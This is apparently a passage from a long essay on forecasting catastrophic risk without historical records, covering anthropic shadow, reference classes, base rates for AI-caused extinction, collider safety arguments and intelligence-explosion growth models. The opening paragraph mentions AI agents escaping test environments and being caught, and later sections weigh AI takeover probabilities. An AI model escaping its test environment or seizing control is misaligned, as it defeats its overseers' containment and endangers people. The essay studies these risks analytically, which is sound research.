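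When an AI agent gets out of a test environment and its developers stop it, the incident is evidence of both how often agents get out and how often people catch them. Developers could measure both rates. If they ran a system 1,000 times without an escape, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% per run on its escape rate under those conditions. That bound is useful, but it covers only that system in those conditions, and the feared catastrophe involves a more capable system that developers have not built.

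titotal considers doing for AI what researchers did for terrorism, by plotting deaths from AI and extending the line. There are too few deaths to establish a trend. If there were enough, the line would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present AI technology, and people are worried about future systems. Someone convinced that future systems will be like today's could accept the tiny figure. Someone who expects a change in kind could not, and the incidents themselves would not show which of them was right.

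### The anthropic shadow

Some writers think that even long records may mislead, because observers can only look back on a history that left observers alive. In their view, finding more evidence cannot remove this bias, which is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of past disasters that nobody could have survived to record.

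They illustrate this with a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets have observers afterwards. Of these, 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, so the frequency among survivors is too low by a factor of 5.5.

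The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For an event that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate based on history deserves no confidence. They expect the bias to affect poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors and whose frequency scientists infer mainly from traces on the Earth. The bias is small for milder disasters. If observers would survive a nuclear war nine times out of ten, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.06.

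Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could undermine their own bound by adding to their model the time early humans needed to become able to study their past. If that step could happen by chance in any year, the bound changed by less than a factor of two, however slow the step was on average. This is because under a high extinction rate, the few lineages that survived to complete the step would mostly have completed it quickly, so their descendants would look back on a shorter history than humans do. The bound failed only if the step took an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, and they found it implausible that chance played so small a part.

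#### The objection

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. He accepts the arithmetic of the supervolcano example but says it addresses the wrong question, because it predicts what the rocks should show if the true risk is already known, while geologists need to estimate the risk from the rocks they have.

An extended version of the example shows the difference. It has 11 periods instead of one and two kinds of planet, with a million of each. The chance of an eruption in each period is one in two on violent planets and one in 11 on calm ones. Humans again have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

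| | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets where people survive all 11 periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one eruption on record | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Survivors on the violent planets see misleadingly quiet records, averaging one eruption where 5.5 would be normal, but there are very few such survivors. Among people who find exactly one eruption in their past, those on calm planets outnumber those on violent planets by about 72 to one. People with that record should therefore conclude that the risk is close to one in 11, the frequency they observe.

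Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect. Long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and this cancels the bias in survivors' records. He imagines a Martian geologist who studies the Earth and would have existed whatever happened here. She can take the record at face value, and he thinks a human geologist should too, because both have the same evidence about eruptions. He also thinks the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested was unnecessary. They set aside the fact that humans survived long enough to become observers, and he thinks they should have counted it as evidence. Their original bound holds whether or not the correction is needed.

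An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches the same conclusion using an imagined planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. People who see a blue sky tend to have had few past catastrophes, but a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, so they can ignore the sky's colour. The author labelled the post "Extremely uncertain".

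Thomas's case seems stronger, at least for the example that started the dispute, but it can be challenged. Counting survivors across many planets treats one's own existence as evidence for a safe planet, and philosophers disagree about when that is legitimate. Thomas thinks people should set their credences by known chances in ordinary situations, however many observers there are, but he expects this to be controversial. The dispute matters little for comparing AI with resource depletion, because it concerns how to interpret a long record of past disasters, and neither AI nor depletion has such a record.

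### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie each developed versions of the doomsday argument, which is meant to work without any record of disasters. It starts from a person's place in the order of human births. If that place can be treated as random, there is a 95% chance that it falls outside the first 5% of all humans who will ever live. In that case, the total number of humans will be at most 20 times the number born so far.

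The result depends on how one counts observers. Suppose either 200 billion humans will ever live or a thousand times as many. Under what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist. A person drawn this way is a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion if the total is the smaller one, so being among them favours an early end. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if drawn from all possible observers. This gives the larger population a thousand times more weight at the start, which cancels the shift towards an early end.

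Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims to avoid this by treating humanity as one of many civilisations of unknown size, and gets a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year under either assumption, or 18% over a century. Beard and colleagues found that other versions of the argument give results ranging from a 20% chance of extinction within a century to less than 2.5% within 5,100 years. They think the argument might help someone choose a prior. It could not help much with the choice between AI and minerals, because it combines every cause of extinction into one estimate, which is the same whichever danger is larger.

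## Which past events count as comparable

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the reference class problem in 1949. Any single event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one the forecaster uses.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat an example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this doesn't settle which figure to use, because the class of Canadian scouts has only one member and neither scouts nor Canadians are a subgroup of the other.

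Simple arithmetic solves the puzzle. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that has to be Alfred. Knowing how the groups overlapped was more useful than any of the three frequencies, but nobody has comparable knowledge about an AI catastrophe or a collapse through depletion.

### Hájek's argument

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probabilities as credences does not solve the problem. A theory that requires only coherent credences has no reference class problem, but it also doesn't help anyone decide what to believe, and Hájek called such accounts "no-theory theories". A theory that also requires credences to fit the evidence must specify which evidence is relevant, which again means choosing a reference class. The oldest definition of probability,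 which counts equally possible cases, has the same difficulty, because someone must decide how to divide the possibilities into cases.

Hájek concluded that conditional probability is the basic kind. One can estimate how likely John Smith is to reach 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but he has no probability of reaching 61 independent of such conditions. Likewise, one can estimate the chance of catastrophe given that AI is a new technology, or given that it is a more capable species, but neither estimate is *the* probability of catastrophe.

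In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert (2020) replies that a physical theory can pick out the right class. The laws of mechanics determine how often a tossed coin would land heads in the long run, whatever class a person puts the toss in. Hubert accepts that nobody can calculate such frequencies for most complex systems, so his reply suits asteroids better than AI companies or commodity markets.

### Probabilities as the output of models

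Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, claims that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies the situation and turns the simplified version into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably reduced her to a woman with a certain gene mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors could simplify differently and get another figure. Neither would be her true risk, and the better method is the one that is calibrated on the patients one cares about. For d events, that means

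p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d

where each p is a prediction and each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The predictions must add up to the number of events that occurred.

With no past cases, d is 0 and both sides of the equation are 0. A method that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million is then as well calibrated as one that puts it at 50%. If the forecast concerns a single future event, the right-hand side will be 0 or 1, so no probability between 0 and 1 can match it. Höltgen thinks calibration on a few grave events is too much to hope for, and he describes the lack of any trusted method as Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

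He does think that a method's good record elsewhere gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust it on a single event. Suppose a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a large population of events. At most about 10% of possible samples of 200 events would show an average error smaller than 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A good record on a large sample is therefore unlikely to be luck. But the argument assumes that the new event comes from the same population as the old ones. Deciding whether AI extinction belongs in the same population as 500 questions about elections and oil prices is another reference class problem, this time about forecasts.

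Roth and Tolbert argue more narrowly that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions and can check them. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 2,000 patients a 30% chance of readmission and another gives each a 10% chance. Once the hospital counts how many return, at least one model will be clearly wrong about that group, and its designers can correct it. Two models therefore cannot both keep fitting the data while disagreeing widely about many people. Roth and Tolbert say the problem remains for a single case, which is what a global catastrophe would be.

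### Base rates for AI extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find base rates for extinction caused by superhuman AI, though he knew it had no precedent. He thought comparisons with past events could give people a starting point to adjust, and he collected dozens of estimates in five classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such comparisons for AI.

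| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Incidents involving existing AI systems | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All five, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

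His summary gives a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. He does not explain how he arrived at either end of the range. The table covers the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. That period would end in 2070 only if superhuman AI had appeared in 2020, so the figures are too high for that date unless most of the danger comes early.

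The choice of class matters most, since the averages for species and for other extinction risks differ by a factor of about 1,200. Choices within a class can matter nearly as much. About half of the species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also divided this 50% by eight, which gives 6.25%, because humans are one of eight species of great ape and he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. Dividing by the 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11%. The right figure depends on whether AI would resemble humans in particular or clever animals in general.

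This estimate also depends on whether time is measured in years or in computation. Humans had not wiped out other species within fifty years of evolving, so measured in years, the estimate should be close to zero. But a superhuman AI might do as much computation in fifty years as all human brains did over the whole period of those extinctions, which would justify using the full figure. Freitas-Groff gave the two assumptions equal weight.

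For earlier inventions, he counted those that might have seemed capable of causing extinction and applied Jeffreys' prior. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

1/(2n + 2)

His figures imply that about 81 inventions have had at least fifty years to do harm, or nine if similar inventions, such as two kinds of explosive, count as one. The result is 0.6% with the first count and 5% with the second, an eightfold difference that depends only on how inventions are grouped.

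He considered AI incidents the least informative class for extinction. He fitted several distributions to the number of deaths per incident, and none passed a statistical test. Most gave a zero chance of eight billion deaths, while the heaviest-tailed gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. The geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean in this row only because he replaced the zeros before calculating it.

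#### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to species, then to other extinction risks, and much less to the rest. These weights affect the result less than one might expect. Equal weights on the five rows would give an arithmetic mean of 2.6% and a geometric mean of about 0.09%.

The type of average matters far more. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the odds, so one very low estimate can pull it down a long way. Estimates of 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of 5% but a geometric mean of about 0.1%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if exactly one class is the right guide and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one, while the geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. The arithmetic mean seems to suit AI better, because "AI is like a species" and "AI is like a defective car" are competing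 views of what AI is. Someone who gives the species view a 50% chance should keep at least half of its estimate, however low the others are. That favours a figure nearer to 4% than to 0.03%, but only for someone who accepts the classes and the weights.

The study also looked at how much of humanity's resources a superhuman AI might come to control, using classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments run. The averages were 16% and 26%. These cases include taxation, which most people would not call a catastrophe, so the figures measure influence more than harm.

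Critics of such exercises talk of "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff concedes that there are many comparisons to choose from, but replies that people can at least see which one a high or low estimate depends on. He adds that only one of his classes, the megafauna killed off after humans arrived, supports a probability above one half.

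A reference class can also suggest why outcomes vary. Between 62% and 80% of megafauna died out in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% did in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans for much longer. Someone who thinks AI will arrive suddenly could justify a higher rate than someone who expects it to arrive gradually.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

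The best-known argument over which past events count as comparable took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. The economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI with the two great increases in the rate of economic growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming, then about 60 times faster again with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

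Hanson's comparison predicts an enormous acceleration, which is hardly reassuring. But he noted that no single farm or factory overtook the rest of the world in the earlier transitions. Others copied the new methods or traded with those who had them. He therefore expected AI to speed up the whole economy, and thought it unlikely that one project would improve its own system until it could overpower everyone else.

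Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought that could happen. He argued that hunters, farmers and factory workers all had much the same brains. The growth rates reflected what human brains could do with better tools, and an AI that redesigned its own mind would change what had stayed constant. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he drew on the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, to argue that a trend is a safe guide only while its causes stay the same. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but once governments tried to exploit this, people came to expect inflation and the relationship no longer held.

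Yudkowsky illustrated this with computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take them nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. All the doublings together would take no more than three years. Real factories and experiments would not speed up at the same rate, but the example shows why forecasters can't simply extend a curve recorded with human engineers to artificial ones.

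Hanson answered that feedback of this kind was not new, because people had always used tools to make better tools. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better ones. Engelbart's ideas spread around the world, but his team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson also distrusted new concepts such as "recursion" until someone had tested them on past cases. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because a better text editor does not change its user's brain.

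Both replies have some force. Yudkowsky gave a good reason to trust Hanson's trend less, but if the trend breaks, growth could be slower or faster than it predicts. The Lucas critique alone does not show that growth would be faster or that one project would dominate. To support those claims, Yudkowsky relied partly on the evolution of humans from apes, a reference class with one member, while Hanson's has two members that differ fourfold in size.

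### Three classes for a collapse through depletion

The same difficulty arises in estimating the base rate of collapse through depletion. A sceptic might start with failed predictions of scarcity. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that more expensive coal would end Britain's industrial growth. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists found a way to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. A German company was doing so commercially by 1913. If the sceptic finds ten such warnings and no catastrophe, the probability that catastrophe will follow the next warning is 1/22, or 4.5%, under Jeffreys' prior. With forty warnings it is 1.2%.

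A pessimist might count the falls of past empires as comparable. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that 41 empires had lasted about 220 years on average, and that old ones were no more likely to end than young ones. At that rate, an empire has a 37% chance of ending within a century. Biologists might use fisheries instead. Boris Worm and colleagues reported in *Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services* (2006) that 29% of fished species had collapsed by 2003, with catches below a tenth of their record high.

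These rates describe different events. An empire can end because its provinces become independent, with few deaths and no shortages, and fish catches can fall because a government sets a strict quota. So neither 37% nor 29% is the probability that a shortage of resources will kill a large share of humanity. Some of the cases are also disputed. The LessWrong participant who cited Easter Island in 2010 was repeating a popular account that the islanders cut down their trees and their population crashed. A 2024 study of ancient islanders' genomes found no sign of such a crash in the 1600s.

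Forecasters can also easily choose a class by its outcome without noticing. A sceptic who counts only failed predictions of scarcity will get a base rate of zero, and a pessimist who counts only societies that collapsed will get 100%. To be fair, the sceptic would also have to count warnings that came true, such as those about Newfoundland's cod, and the pessimist would have to count societies that ran short of something and adapted.

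Knowing what caused past outcomes can help in choosing between these classes. Metals have owners and prices, like the commodities in the failed predictions, while an unregulated aquifer is closer to a fishery. But the Lucas critique also applies to the sceptic's argument, because the repeated failure of past warnings depended on people finding substitutes, often with the help of cheap energy. Those who fear an energy decline expect substitution to become harder, but they still need to show that it will, just as Yudkowsky needed separate evidence that AI would improve itself quickly.

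### Past predictions of doom

Some people class warnings about AI and warnings about depletion together as predictions that the world is about to end. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and there have been many similar prophecies. If 100 such predictions had all failed, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 3% on the chance that the next one comes true, which is below Ord's 10% for AI. This bound assumes that a warning from AI researchers is no better founded than the typical prophecy. Even if that were true, a 3% chance of extinction would be alarming.

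The long list of failed predictions shows that people predict doom readily, so a prediction is weak evidence of danger. It should not lower the estimated risk unless people are more likely to give a warning when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. Suppose somebody puts a risk at 1% and then hears a warning. If people would give that warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 1%. If they would give it 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 3%.

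No list of past predictions could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Humanity's survival is still evidence that extinction is rare, as Thomas argued about natural disasters. But a forecaster who has already accounted for that survival would count the same evidence twice if they also treated failed predictions of extinction as evidence.

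A prediction may also fail because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. The worst did not happen, but it would be a mistake to count the warning as a false alarm. Pessimists' failed predictions also should not all count equally, since the outcome of some, like Ehrlich's lost bet with Simon, depended on the choice of decade.

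### Using several classes at once

A forecaster should define the outcome before looking for cases, and should include cases where it did not happen. Classes that overlap heavily should share one weight, as Freitas-Groff arranged, or a popular comparison will count several times. It also helps to set the weights before calculating the result, and to publish the result with each class left out in turn and under both kinds of average.

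None of this determines which classes belong on the list or how much weight each deserves. Forecasters who make thousands of predictions about hospital patients can learn the weights from the results, but those forecasting a single global catastrophe have to rely on their own judgement about which past events resemble it.

Further evidence may not remove the effect of that judgement. Freitas-Groff recommends starting from a base rate and multiplying its odds by the strength of any new evidence. Suppose two people accept his table, but one starts from the arithmetic mean of 3.75% and the other from the geometric mean of 0.032%. Both then see evidence that would be ten times more likely if an AI catastrophe were coming than if it were not. The first person's estimate rises to 28% and the second's to 0.3%, still nearly a hundredfold apart.

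## Whether a model of the mechanism can replace a record

When no past event is closely comparable, a forecaster can study how the feared event would come about. Physicists did this for two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. They had no record of collider disasters, so they had to argue for safety from theory and from similar collisions in nature.

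### Collider safety

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that critics feared. A collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. It might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth's atoms into more of itself. Or it might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

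Physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often at higher energies than any collider reaches. This is a record of a kind, but physicists need theory to apply it to colliders. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates flies off at high speed, while beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which has more chance to react with ordinary matter. One team estimated how much strange matter cosmic rays would produce by hitting each other in open space, and how much of it new stars would absorb. The absorbed matter would make stars explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how often strange matter can form this way. The team concluded that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

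The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the calculated risk. Five years after RHIC started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument did not account for the observation selection effect. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the correction may have been unnecessary, but the original reviewers had not considered whether it was needed.

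Two physicists assessed the danger of black holes at the LHC with several arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Any black hole the collider made should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics does not seem to allow. If it somehow did, cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, and these would have destroyed the stars at much younger ages than astronomers observe.

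Nearly all the confidence in the LHC's safety comes from the argument, and little comes from its own history. It began high-energy collisions in 2010, and by the rule of three, 16 years without a disaster give an upper bound of about 19% on the annual probability of one.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculation of risk gives the probability of catastrophe if the calculation is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound, and write P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then

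P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is wrong and that, if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is wrong adds 1 in a million to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is right adds just under 1 in a billion. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

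Ord and colleagues give reasons to think a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is, if anything, optimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained an error.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of a 1954 American hydrogen bomb understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they expected at most 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another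 used metric ones. Rechecking the calculations would have saved the spacecraft but would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate.

The formula lowers high estimates in the same way. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and a reader thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5%, or 64.5%. The formula is closely related to shrinkage, because the result always lies between the argument's figure and her fallback figure.

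P(X|not A) is the hardest term to estimate. In their LHC example, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good reason for a figure that low. But there is also no record from which to estimate it, so any estimate still depends on the choice of reference class.

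Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the risk from error is 1 in a billion. Arguments that depend on the same physics give less protection, because one mistake could undermine them all.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one is safe. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they reply, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that, even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the best estimate would be about one in ten million.

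### Models of an intelligence explosion

World3 is a model of how depletion might lead to collapse. For an intelligence explosion, economists have adapted a model of how research drives growth. In its simplest form, AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and c is a constant. Better software is like having more researchers, so A affects its own growth. Growth explodes if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1, because each improvement then makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI is doing the research.

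*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings, or a 500-fold improvement, take 17 months. They would take 41 months with r at 1, and about 76 with r at 0.8 and the same β. With r at 1.39, the model reaches infinite progress after 19 months, which Chan and colleagues take as the point where it breaks down.

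#### Two conditions

In the simple model, many weak researchers can replace one good one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he instead divides AI research into tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do at first. He finds that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware requires two kinds of rapid progress.

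- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the tasks left to humans hold everything up. With 90% of tasks automated and every task strictly essential, research can never go more than ten times as fast as human staff could manage alone.
- Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If it grows too slowly, AI companies spread the same hardware over more and more tasks, and the supply of automated research hardly increases.

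For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return, the number of doublings gained for every doubling of research effort. Both returns must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. He combines four studies of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and gets a continuous efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year. For research effort he uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown at 0.86 a year. The efficiency return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is only just above 1.

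The estimate of the capability return starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. He also has to assume how easily one research task can substitute for another. His central figures give a capability return of 3.45.

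All these inputs are uncertain, so he drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because one study found that most past gains came from changes that help only very large systems.

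The 49% is the share of simulations in which the conditions for an explosion held, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the evidence. He warns that it "is not the probability" of an explosion. The model also leaves out two factors. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion, and AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions could bring one about sooner.

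The formula of Ord and colleagues shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is adequate, and puts the chance of an explosion at 49% if it is. If she puts the chance at 10% if the model is inadequate, her overall estimate is about 30%. If she puts it at 60% instead, because she thinks the model leaves out the strongest feedback, her overall estimate is about 55%. Doubt about this model can therefore lower or raise the estimate, whereas doubt about the collider argument could only raise it, because that risk was already close to zero.

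Tom Cunningham and co-authors also separate capability from efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Tadepalli explains that they focus on measuring how strongly research output responds to better AI, whereas he derives those responses from a model of tasks. His method needs more assumptions but makes better use of past data. Direct measurements that agreed with his figures would support them more strongly than another simulation with the same model, because the two methods could go wrong in different ways.

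### How fast, and how predictable

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) questions the idea that growth would become infinite by a particular date. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. A person or an AI system has to design, train and deploy a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, so progress can't become infinite in that period, however large each step is.

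In Yudkowsky's example, researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If making a new chip always takes at least a month, the first five doublings take about 35 months, and later ones take a month each. That is still a 4,000-fold improvement in the following year. Ord thinks growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is the natural outcome of a strong feedback loop. His argument removes the mathematical singularity, but it does little to address the worry that years of progress could happen within months.

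Li and colleagues ask how well an observer could predict the date of an explosion. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and each one makes the next likely to arrive sooner. If each improvement doubles software quality and the estimates from Chan and colleagues are used, the average time left before the explosion is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling. The middle 90% of outcomes fall between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait.

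| Expected wait for next doubling | Average time left | Middle 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 10 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |

The range narrows in months but stays just as wide relative to the time left. Astronomers tracking an asteroid usually do better, because each observation improves their estimate of its orbit. In the model, observers remain uncertain about how long future discoveries will take, and they can't learn that from past ones. Li and colleagues stress that this holds only if the model is right and observers already know its parameters; observers who don't know them can still learn from past discoveries. They also say that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

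A government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while the expected wait was still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late. People still publish forecasts with specific dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), for example, cites a November update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

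In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this explosive type to two thousand years of world population. The curve fitted the past well, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and there are about eight billion people. The forecast failed because people began having fewer children, which the equation did not allow for.

### Thorstad's objections

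The philosopher David Thorstad also uses this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but denies that they would then improve themselves fast enough, and for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is so extraordinary that it deserves very low credence until there is very strong evidence for it.

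His other objections concern growth.

1. Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s.
2. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instant and the rest does not change, the program runs only ten times as fast.
3. Energy, materials and the laws of physics limit growth. The smallest parts of the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
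4. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best steady, linear gains.

The newer models already include the first two of these objections. Tadepalli's human-only tasks are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that returns can outrun that difficulty. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so research effort had to rise 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That is a return of about five, far above the threshold of 1. This estimate leaves out the rising cost of chip factories, and more transistors are not the same as more intelligence, but it shows that ideas can become much harder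 to find without ruling out an explosion.

Physical limits would end any intelligence explosion eventually, but not necessarily early. Thorstad argues against the prospect of a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, whereas Chan and colleagues are concerned with years of progress compressed into months, which would need much less growth.

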